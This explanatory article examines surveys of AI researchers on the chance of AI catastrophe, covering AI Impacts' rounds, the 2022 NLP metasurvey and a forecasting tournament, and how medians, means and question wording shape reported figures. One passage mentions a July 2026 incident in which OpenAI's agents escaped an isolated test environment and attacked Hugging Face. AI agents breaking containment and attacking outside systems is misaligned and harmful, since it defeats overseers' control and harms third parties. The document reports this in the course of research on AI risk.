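# What surveys of AI experts say about the chance of an AI catastrophe

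## What these surveys ask and what their numbers mean

Surveys of AI experts ask people who research artificial intelligence, or who study its dangers, what they expect the technology to do and how soon. Some ask about the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war. Newspapers and magazines often quote the answers, usually as a single percentage meant to represent the field's opinion.

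Three such surveys were running at about the same time in mid-2022. In one, 36% of researchers agreed that an AI catastrophe was plausible. In the other two, the median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe were 5% and 3%. All three figures have been cited as what AI experts believe about catastrophe, but they conflict much less than they seem to. The 36% is a share of respondents, while the 5% and 3% are probabilities, each the middle answer when the responses are ranked. Some disagreement remains, and at least part of it comes from how the questions were worded and who was asked.

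### The four survey efforts

The 36% comes from the NLP Community Metasurvey of May and June 2022, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, said whether they agreed with each of 32 statements and then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

The 5% comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the group sent its Expert Survey on Progress in AI to people who had published at leading AI venues. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports a median of 5% for the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. On a closely related question, the median was 5% in 2023 and 10% in the 2024 round, which was not published until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek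 lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account.

The 3% figure comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It is the domain experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The institute recruited these experts for their knowledge of one risk, such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. The other participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.

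In the remaining, older survey, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) questioned machine-learning researchers in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports their forecasts. Their median answer was 2% on a question similar to the one that produced AI Impacts' 5%.

### Counting people and stating odds

Respondents to the NLP metasurvey read a statement that AI decisions could plausibly cause, this century, a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". They chose among agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree and disagree, and the 36% is the share who chose agree or weakly agree. Respondents did not give a probability, so someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% could both agree. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey and participants in the tournament each gave a percentage, and the analysts then had to summarize hundreds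 of percentages as one.

A made-up example shows how much a survey's result depends on the way many answers are reduced to one number. Ten researchers each state the probability that advanced AI will lead to human extinction, and their answers, from lowest to highest, are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30 and 80 per cent.

| Summary figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median (halfway between the fifth and sixth answers) | 5% |
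| Mean (all answers added up, divided by ten) | 14.3% |
| Share who give at least 10% | 40% |
| Share who give more than 10% | 20% |
| Share who call extinction "plausible", if the word means a chance of 1% or more | 80% |
| Share who call it "plausible", if the word means a chance of 30% or more | 20% |

The individual answers are the same in every row. The last two people's answers account for 110 of the 143 points that make up the mean. If the most worried person answered 11% instead of 80%, the mean would drop to 7.4% and the median would not change.

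The real answers have much the same shape. In the 2022 round, the median probability given to the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%. Of the respondents, 48% gave it at least a 10% chance and 25% gave it no chance. Only about 27% were in between, and the median falls in that small group. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) shows every respondent's answer side by side, which is more informative than any single figure.

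The median shows what the respondent in the middle thinks. The mean is closer to a forecast, because it is the probability someone would arrive at if they believed each respondent was equally likely to have the right probability and couldn't tell which one did. A few very high answers, including careless ones, can also pull the mean upwards. Neither is the correct number in general, but a mean from one survey is not comparable with a median from another.

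People still confuse the mean with the median. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* gives 5% as the "mean prediction" of the 2023 round, both for AI causing extinction at some point and for its doing so within a hundred years. The 5% was the median in both cases. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports means of 16.2% and 14.4%, respectively. The paper has a smaller slip of its own, in how it describes a threshold. One passage reports that between 41% and 51% of respondents see a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, but the caption to the chart of the same results puts the threshold at 10% or higher. In the invented group, where two people answered exactly 10%, 40% of answers were 10% or higher and 20% were greater than 10%.

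### Which event, and given what

Two medians can also differ because the questions were about different events. Several terms recur in these questionnaires, and their definitions matter more than the terms themselves.

By AI Impacts' definition, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts tells respondents to consider whether machines could do this and to ignore whether anyone would let them.

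*Catastrophe* has no settled meaning. The tournament defines it as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, which is over 800 million people at today's population. The Forecasting Research Institute used nearly the same threshold when it questioned experts again in spring 2026, according to Insider.gr's Greek retelling of a Bloomberg article. The NLP metasurvey instead uses nuclear war as its threshold and leaves respondents to imagine how bad that would be.

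In the tournament, *extinction* means that the human population falls below 5,000. AI Impacts does not define the word, and some of its questions combine it with *disempowerment*, a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A researcher who expects people to survive indefinitely under the control of machines can give the same answer to a combined question as one who expects everyone to die. As Portfolio points out, the result is not a probability of extinction, though headlines often treat it as one.

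Then there is the matter of what a respondent has to take for granted. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another thing happens. The question behind AI Impacts' 5% in 2022 begins by telling respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. To get from such an answer to a plain probability of disaster takes a second number, the chance that HLMI ever arrives:

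P(disaster) = P(disaster, given HLMI) × P(HLMI) + P(disaster, given no HLMI) × P(no HLMI)

A researcher might think that HLMI has a 70% chance of ever existing, that it would have a 10% chance of ending in disaster if it did, and that AI short of HLMI poses no such danger. Her estimate of the chance of disaster would be 10% assuming HLMI exists, and 7% without that assumption. If she also thinks that only half of that 7% falls before 2100, her estimate for a question with that deadline would be 3.5%. She could therefore honestly answer 10% to AI Impacts' question, which assumed HLMI and concerned the long run with no deadline, and 3.5% to the tournament's question, which ran to 2100 and assumed nothing about HLMI.

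### Where the practice came from

Computer scientists were asked questions like these as early as 1972, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues. Some gave a view on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who did called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Michie described the poll in only a few lines.

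The modern form owes a good deal to the Oxford philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 and published a short account in 2014. The full results are in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They defined HLMI as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a lower bar than AI Impacts later set. They told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". AI Impacts' question uses the same five-step scale, with human extinction as the example of the worst outcome. Some of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had doubts about the assumption, since 28 of the 170 had ticked "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely.

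On average, respondents put 18% on the worst outcome. That is a mean, and it hides large differences between the groups.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 6% |
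| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 18% |

A *sampling frame* is the list from which a survey's organisers draw the people they invite. Müller and Bostrom used four. The *response rate* is the proportion of those invited who reply. Theirs was a respectable 31% overall, but it ranged from 65% at the conferences on general intelligence to 10% among the Greek researchers. The conference group made up a fifth of those invited but 42% of those who replied, and its members were also the most worried. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, instead of the number who replied, lowers the 18% to about 12%.

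That correction deals only with uneven replies between groups. Within a group, people who reply may think differently from those who don't, and the resulting error is called *non-response bias*. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, declined to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Worried that other sceptics had also declined without saying so, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them to reply, and three did. Their answers did not suggest that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three people are too few to settle the matter, and the comparison covered only dates, not the chance of catastrophe.

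An audience that chose to attend an event shows more clearly how far self-selection might move a survey's result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University with a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 round. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. The 34-point gap can't all be attributed to self-selection, because the wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but it is a reason for caution about any survey whose respondents select themselves.

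### What a survey of opinion can establish

Müller and Bostrom wrote that they aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions. Grace and colleagues similarly caution that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". Their respondents know AI research, but that doesn't make them skilled forecasters. The answers also differ so much that most must be wrong, although averaging many poor guesses can sometimes produce a decent one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, says expert surveys capture the beliefs of people with direct knowledge of technical progress, and lists selection effects and sensitivity to wording among their weaknesses.

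A survey with a sound sample can show what a group believes, which is sometimes worth knowing even if the group is mistaken. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of its survey, notes that people have often claimed or assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. The public could take comfort if that were true, but the survey answers refute it, even if every worried respondent is wrong.

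Grace also argues that the guesses deserve some weight, because any decision to speed up or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about the future, and the estimates of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of the official who decides. This is reasonable, but it assumes that AI researchers guess better than other people about this particular question, which the survey cannot show. Normally one would check their track record, but there is none for human extinction, and the fact that it hasn't happened yet is compatible with both a 5% forecast and a 0.05% forecast. The nearest substitute is to ask the same people questions with earlier deadlines and score their answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do.

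## The AI Impacts surveys of conference authors

In December 2024 AI Impacts sent its questionnaire to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI venues. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, and AI Impacts removed nearly a quarter of the replies because it had invited those people by mistake. That left 1,580 replies. On the most general of three versions of the question, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of human power, was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Pooling the 1,489 answers to all three versions gives a mean of 18.2%, with 51% of respondents at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more. A Czech press account, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same median and mean, rounded.

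Even the newest round is fairly old. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but respondents answered about nineteen months before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania dates the sharper public argument about AI risk to that incident. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the round "the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time", which can't be right, since the same page gives 2,778 respondents for the previous round.

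On the general question, the median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% fourteen months later, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A slight increase in worry among AI researchers is much nearer the truth than a doubling. The median overstates the change because of which numbers people write down when asked for a probability.

### How AI Impacts ran the four rounds

| Round | Whom AI Impacts invited | Invitations | Replies | Response rate |
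|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | about 4,270 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | about 18,500 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | Authors at the same six venues in 2023 | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% |

Katja Grace told the Future of Life Institute podcast that the project started by writing to everyone at NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. She said it expanded to six venues in 2023 to include some less centred on machine learning. The four additions are ICLR, another machine-learning conference; AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI more broadly; and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

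The expansion makes it harder to compare 2022 with 2023, because a difference between those rounds may come from the new respondents rather than from changed opinions. The 2023 and 2024 rounds are easier to compare because they drew on the same six venues and used the same general question, although the response rate fell by a third.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the 2023 round as a rerun of the previous two, with almost all the questions identical. The group offered each respondent $50 that year, which gives people with no strong feelings about the subject a reason to reply. Critics still object to the sample and to the framing of the questions, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and AI Impacts has replied to such objections.

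AI Impacts assigns many of its questions at random, so no respondent answers every question. This keeps the survey short enough for busy people to finish. It also lets AI Impacts give different versions of a question to comparable groups, so any difference in their answers comes from either the wording or chance. But fewer people answer each version. In 2022, 738 people replied to the survey, but only 162 answered the question about losing control of AI.

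### Four questions about the worst outcome

AI Impacts has asked about catastrophe in four ways, and press reports tend to run them together.

The *HLMI-value question* is the oldest of the four and the only one in the 2016 round. It assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and respondents divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The question sets no deadline for these outcomes. Extinction is only an example of the worst outcome, so respondents may also count other disasters as extremely bad.

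The *general question* is how likely further progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It does not mention HLMI or a deadline, and respondents give a single number instead of filling in five boxes.

The *control question* covers the same outcome, but only if it results from human inability to control future advanced AI systems. A war that people deliberately fought with AI weapons might count under the general question but not this one.

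The *hundred-year question* is the general question with a time limit: the extinction or disempowerment has to happen within the next 100 years.

AI Impacts says in its FAQ that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered the HLMI-value question and one of the other three. About half got the general question, and the rest were split roughly evenly between the control question and the hundred-year question.

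The table below shows the results, with dashes for missing figures. A median limits the share of respondents who can have answered 10% or more. If the median is 5%, for example, that share is at most half. Where only this limit is known, the last column gives it instead of the exact share.

| Question | Round | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI-value ("extremely bad") | 2016 | 5% | – | at most 50% |
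| | 2022 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 5% | – | 38% |
| General | 2022 | 5% | – | at most 50% |
| | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 41% to 50% |
| | 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | at least 50% |
| Control | 2022 | 10% | – | at least 50% |
| | 2023 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | 2023 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% to 50% |
| General, control and hundred-year pooled | 2024 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

The shares reported by Grace and colleagues must count answers of 10% or more, not only answers above 10%. The highest share is 51.4%, and if that many of the people who answered a question had given more than 10%, the median for that question would have been above 10%. None of the 2023 medians was. The sentence that IFLScience and others have quoted from the paper therefore slightly overstates how worried the respondents were.

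Respondents gave higher estimates on the control question than on the general question in both 2022 and 2023. These results are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is only one of the outcomes the general question covers and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But the 2023 means differed by 3.2 percentage points, which is more than chance would usually produce in groups of that size. Mentioning loss of control seems to have raised the estimates.

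AI Impacts draws a more reassuring conclusion from having four versions of the question. It argues that the median respondent gives at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar across thousands of researchers and all the wordings, so the finding does not depend on one phrase. It adds that the hundred-year answers support the general ones, because anyone who sees a 5% chance within a century must see at least a 5% chance overall. This is true, but agreement between medians is weaker evidence than it looks when most people choose from a handful of numbers. On the HLMI-value question, for example, the share of respondents who gave 10% or more fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023, but the median stayed at 5%.

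Over the same period as that fall, researchers came to expect HLMI much sooner. Portfolio puts the year by which they saw a 50% chance of HLMI at 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The largest shift, from 2059 to 2047, came with a smaller share of respondents giving high odds of an extremely bad result. The change of venues may explain part of this, but there is no sign that expecting AI sooner means expecting it to go worse.

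It is also unclear what respondents picture when AI Impacts tells them to assume HLMI, which is defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when every occupation would be automated, the forecast was 2098, 56 years later than the forecast for HLMI. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Some respondents may be imagining machines much weaker than the definition describes when they estimate how badly HLMI might turn out.

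The 2016 survey also asked about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves very rapidly. A common argument for expecting disaster is that this would happen so fast that people would lose control of events. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that only 29% of respondents called the argument for such an explosion likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, while 50% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty. Most respondents did not accept the fastest scenario, yet the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was still 5%. Some may have believed in a slower route to catastrophe, or simply not ruled one out.

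### Why the median doubled and the mean barely moved

People who estimate a probability without a formula tend to pick round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%, and rarely say 7%. If nearly all the answers are round numbers, the median will be one too, so it won't rise gradually from 5% to 6% as opinion shifts. It will stay at 5% until just over half the respondents answer 10% or more, and then jump to 10%.

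Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 25 answer 1%, 28 answer 5%, 22 answer 10%, 15 answer 25% and 10 answer 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 14.6%. If four of the people who answered 5% change their answer to 10%, the median becomes 10%, because only 49 answers are now below 10%, and the mean rises to 14.8%. A newspaper could truthfully report that the median estimate had doubled, even though 96 of the 100 researchers had not changed their answers.

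Among the published summaries, the best evidence that real answers clustered in this way comes from the HLMI-value question in 2022. 48% of respondents gave 10% or more to the worst outcome, and the median was 5%, so at least 50% gave 5% or less. Together the two groups make up at least 98% of respondents, which leaves at most about 2%, allowing for rounding, who could have answered between 5% and 10%. This fits the clustering explanation, which requires few answers in that range.

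The HLMI-value question may encourage round numbers because respondents have to make five figures add up to 100%, but the published percentiles for the general question, which has no such constraint, are also all round. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that respondents to the 2023 extinction questions gave free-form numerical answers rather than choosing from a list. For 2024, Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reads a 25th percentile of 1%, a median of 10% and a 75th percentile of 25% off the chart. For 2023, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, puts the middle 90% of answers to the general question between 0% and 70%, with a median of 5%. If respondents had used the whole scale freely, some of these percentiles should have been numbers like 3% or 12%.

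This evidence is indirect. A count of how many people wrote each number (5, 6 and so on) would be better. Anyone can make one, because the 2023 answers are public and AI Impacts released a reanalysis of them with open-source code in December 2024.

A rise of roughly three to seven percentage points in the share of respondents answering 10% or more was enough to make the median jump between 2023 and 2024. In 2023 that share was 51.4% for one of the three extinction questions, which must have been the control question because it was the only one with a median of 10%. For the general and hundred-year questions, the share was between 41.2% and 50%. Weighting the three questions by how many people answered each gives a pooled share of between 44% and 48% for 2023. In 2024 the share was 51%, which put the median at 10% or more.

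Clustering does not explain everything, however. If seven in a hundred respondents had moved from 5% to 10% and nobody else had changed, the mean would have risen by 0.35 percentage points. On the general question it rose by 2.1 points. Either respondents with higher estimates also raised them, or the 2024 sample happened to include a few more such respondents.

Chance could produce a good part of such a rise. Kauk gives the standard deviation of the 2023 answers, a measure of their spread, as 23 percentage points. Suppose the answers in 2024 were equally spread out and that about half of the 1,489 people, or 745, got the general question, as in 2023. The standard error, which is the typical size of a purely accidental difference between the two means, is then

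√(23² / 1,321 + 23² / 745) ≈ 1.05 percentage points

The observed rise is almost exactly twice the standard error, about the point at which statisticians conventionally begin to treat a difference as real. The standard error accounts only for random sampling variation, not for the fall in the response rate from 15% to 10%, which could have changed the mix of people who replied. Concern probably rose somewhat between the two rounds, by about an eighth if measured by the mean, but the figures don't support a doubling.

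A small number of very high answers also raises the mean. If the middle 90% of answers in 2023 ran up to 70%, then about one respondent in twenty gave 70% or more. Their answers contribute at least 3.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. Without them, the mean would have been around 13%, and the median would probably still have been 5%.

Hanania looks instead at the spread of the answers, and concludes from the 2024 chart that the field "can't agree on anything". That is fair about the size of the risk, since the 25th percentile estimate is 1% and the 75th is 25%. But these figures also mean that at least three quarters of the respondents gave 1% or more, so most of them agree that the danger is not negligible.

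In November 2026 Kauk put the general question, word for word, to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10%, the same as the researchers' median in 2024. The middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the researchers' answers in 2023 had varied five times as much. Kauk suspects that their answers reflect what people have written about the subject, including the published polls, so the models' agreement is not independent support for the 10% figure.

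### Optimists who fear the worst

In the HLMI-value question, each respondent must divide 100% among good and bad outcomes. The answers can therefore be used to check whether the researchers who give high odds of extinction are pessimists and the others are optimists.

A hypothetical respondent might give a 35% chance to an extremely good outcome, 30% to on balance good, 15% to neutral, 12% to on balance bad and 8% to extremely bad. She can consistently think that a good outcome is more than three times as likely as a bad one and still see about a one in twelve chance of something like human extinction.

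Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That group made up about a third of all respondents. Similarly, 59% of the net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. AI Impacts concludes that few respondents were confident optimists or confident pessimists.

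The pattern goes back to the first round in 2016, when the median answers to the HLMI-value question were 20% for extremely good, 25% for on balance good, 20% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 5% for extremely bad. These add up to 80% because each median was calculated separately. Quoting only the first or last of these medians makes the respondents sound more complacent or gloomier than they were.

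This mixture of views may help explain why high estimates of risk do not lead to a common demand to slow down. In 2024 AI Impacts asked what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, so 63% preferred the current pace or a faster one. Support for a much slower pace had grown from 5% to 9%. Yet 51% put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If the same percentages hold among everyone who took part, at least 14% of respondents gave a risk that high and still did not prefer a slower pace. Some of them may think the benefits are worth the gamble, and others may doubt that going slower would make AI safer, but the percentages don't show how many hold each view. Support for more research on AI safety was much wider, at 72%.

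Most respondents worry about other harms before extinction. AI Impacts also asked how much concern various harmful scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents said that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% were as concerned about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations, and growing inequality. The figure was 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

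Those answers are compatible with the probabilities. Many respondents regard false information as a problem that already exists or is nearly certain to come, so a disaster with a one-in-ten chance and no deadline can easily rank below it on a list that covers only thirty years. But 46% is a large share for a scenario that many people still think of as science fiction. For each of the eleven scenarios named in the 2023 survey, at least a third of respondents thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted.

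## The 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers estimate the probability of a disaster. Michael and colleagues instead asked NLP researchers whether they agreed or disagreed with a set of statements, and to guess their colleagues' views. Among those who either agreed or disagreed, 36% found an AI catastrophe plausible.

This two-part design followed the PhilPapers Surveys, in which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers asked other philosophers what they believed and, separately, what they thought their colleagues believed. Michael and colleagues suspected that NLP researchers often misjudge one another's views. A researcher who misjudges them may waste effort defending a view that most colleagues already hold, or build an argument on a premise that few of them accept.

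Only one of the 32 statements was about catastrophe. Others covered anonymous peer review, the influence of private companies and the carbon footprint of large models. The organisers advertised the survey as being about issues under public discussion in NLP, so few people can have volunteered, or stayed away, because of the statement on catastrophe.

### Who took part

Michael and colleagues wanted the views of active researchers, whom they defined as people with at least two publications in the previous three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. By their count, 6,323 people met this definition. Anyone who did NLP research could fill in the questionnaire, and 480 people completed it. Of these, 327 were active researchers by the survey's definition, about 5% of the 6,323. The published results cover only these 327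 people.

Most participants came through open advertising rather than from a list of invitees, so the survey has no conventional response rate. The organisers wrote to the ACL's mailing list, posted on Twitter and in Slack channels, and handed out flyers and stickers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin. They also sent personal invitations to 568 authors with eight or more recent papers, hoping to reach senior people. They promised to donate $10 for each respondent to a charity of that person's choice.

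Twitter brought in 37% of respondents, the largest group, and the ACL's mailing list another 21%. Respondents were mostly academics (73%, against 22% from industry), and 41% were faculty or senior managers. The share of women, 25%, was close to the 24% at an earlier ACL conference. The sample was less representative by region. The United States had 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, while Asia and the Pacific had 8% of respondents and 26% of members. The organisers noticed during the survey that few replies were coming from China and posted the questionnaire on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, with little success.

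They did not reweight the answers to correct for this. They had no reliable figures on the make-up of their target group, only on ACL members in general. So few people in Asia had replied that giving each of them more weight would mostly have magnified random variation, and those few may also have been unusual. These are good reasons, but the 36% is still a figure for 327 volunteers, most of them in the United States.

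### What counts as agreeing

Michael and colleagues left a neutral option off the four-point scale to make people choose a side, and told them to pick one of the weak answers if their view was only "depends, leaning positive" or the reverse. Anyone unable to choose could call the question ill-posed, say they knew too little about it, or decline to answer.

The 36% combines firm agreement with even very slight leanings toward it, and Michael and colleagues warn that their totals probably include many people who do not hold the view strongly. The figure also excludes everyone who chose one of the three options other than agreeing or disagreeing. Fewer than 20% of respondents did so on any one statement, so the share of all 327 who agreed could be as low as about 29%.

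The statement concerned a catastrophe caused by "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" and at least as harmful as a nuclear war. It did not mention extinction, and some people would survive most versions of a nuclear war, so a respondent could agree with the statement and still think that AI could not cause human extinction.

Even in a perfectly random sample of 327 people, chance would give the 36% a margin of about five percentage points either way.

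### Women and minority respondents

Women (46%) and respondents who considered themselves members of an under-represented minority in NLP (53%) were more likely to agree than respondents as a whole. Minority respondents made up 26% of the sample. If the people who took no side were spread evenly between minority respondents and everyone else, the rate among everyone else was about 30%, some 23 points lower. The survey included only 81 women and 85 minority respondents, so the figure for each group has a margin of error of roughly eleven points, but Michael and colleagues found the differences too large to attribute to chance.

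Michael and colleagues suggested in their 2022 preprint that these groups have less faith that anyone will manage a dangerous technology well because technology has already harmed them disproportionately. They also wondered whether minority researchers expect to suffer from powerful AI sooner than society as a whole. The second idea fits the statement less well, since a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war would harm nearly everyone. Both explanations are guesses, because the survey did not collect people's reasons for their answers.

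The paper doesn't break down responses to this statement by sector or region, though it does for some others. For instance, 82% of academics but only 58% of people in industry agreed that private firms have too much influence on the field, and respondents in the United States were about twice as likely as those in Europe to agree that a language model could understand language. The paper also lists the ten strongest correlations between belonging to a group and giving a particular answer. (A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no relationship.) The weakest of the ten, at 0.19, is between minority status and the catastrophe statement. No correlation between that statement and a sector or country made the list, so none can be stronger than 0.19. Industry and academia could still differ considerably, since the 0.19 correlation went with a 23-point gap for minority respondents.

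### What researchers expected of their colleagues

After each block of statements, respondents guessed what share of the target group would agree with each statement, choosing from five ranges: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100%. Michael and colleagues averaged the guesses by treating each range as its midpoint, so a guess of 20–40% counted as 30%.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
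| NLP research will have a positive impact on the world in future | 87% | 71% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards artificial general intelligence | 57% | 57% |
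| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

Guesses of how many respondents would agree with the statement on catastrophe averaged 37%, close to the actual figure of about 36%. This doesn't mean that most individuals guessed right. If everyone had picked the correct range, 20–40%, the average would have been 30%, so a fair number must have expected more agreement than there was. People who are unsure also tend to guess near the middle, and all 32 average guesses fell between 35% and 73%, so a statement with this level of support was easy to get right on average.

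Still, only three of the 32 statements had a lower average guess than the catastrophe statement, and only three had less actual support. NLP researchers in 2022 knew that a substantial minority of their colleagues shared this worry. So a general belief that no colleague took the subject seriously was not what kept it out of ordinary scientific conversation.

Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views most on scaling, which means making existing kinds of model bigger and training them on more data. They expected nearly half their colleagues to believe that scaling would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, but 17% did. More than twice as many found an AI catastrophe plausible, so most of that group did not believe that scaling alone would solve the field's problems.

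In 2017, Dražen Prelec and two colleagues proposed a method for drawing conclusions from such guesses. It favours whichever answer is more popular than people predicted, on the theory that a well-informed minority knows both the right answer and that most people will miss it. Michael and colleagues mention the method but note that it has had mixed results with forecasts, and they don't treat its answers as true. On catastrophe, the gap between predicted and actual support was one point, which is too small to mean much. The method would favour the view that AI could transform society, which was 16 points more popular than predicted.

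### Who agreed

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of what a human mind can do. Michael and colleagues did not define the term and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the field should adopt. Answers to the four statements on AGI and major risks were all positively correlated. People who found a catastrophe plausible were more likely to see recent progress as a step towards AGI, to want more attention paid to AGI, and to expect an upheaval in society.

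The relationships outside that block were weaker. Michael and colleagues list the twenty strongest correlations between statements on different topics, the weakest of which is 0.28, and none involves the catastrophe statement. Respondents' views on language models, peer review or the role of industry therefore did little to predict whether they feared a catastrophe.

Michael and colleagues also used principal component analysis to look for groups of answers that tend to vary together. One group, which they labelled "Concern about Fast Progress", consists mainly of the views that AGI is important, that it is getting closer and that it is unethical to release systems that are easy to misuse. Fear of catastrophe appears in another group, "Deep Learning Pessimism", together with the views that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value, that work on explaining how models reach their outputs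 is on the wrong track, and that NLP will not do the world good. Fear of catastrophe is not among the five strongest items in the first group.

So some respondents may have agreed because they expected AI to become very powerful, and others because they thought poorly of the methods behind it. Someone who believes that researchers do not understand their own systems could fear a disaster from a bad system as easily as from a very capable one. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because each bundle accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers, and Michael and colleagues caution that people do not divide neatly into camps.

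Most respondents who found a catastrophe plausible also expected NLP to have a good effect on the world. Optimists about NLP were less likely to find a catastrophe plausible (32%, compared with 60% of those who did not expect a good effect), but there were many more of them. Of all respondents, 23% held both views. That is close to two thirds of the 36% who found a catastrophe plausible, and perhaps more, depending on how many people took no side.

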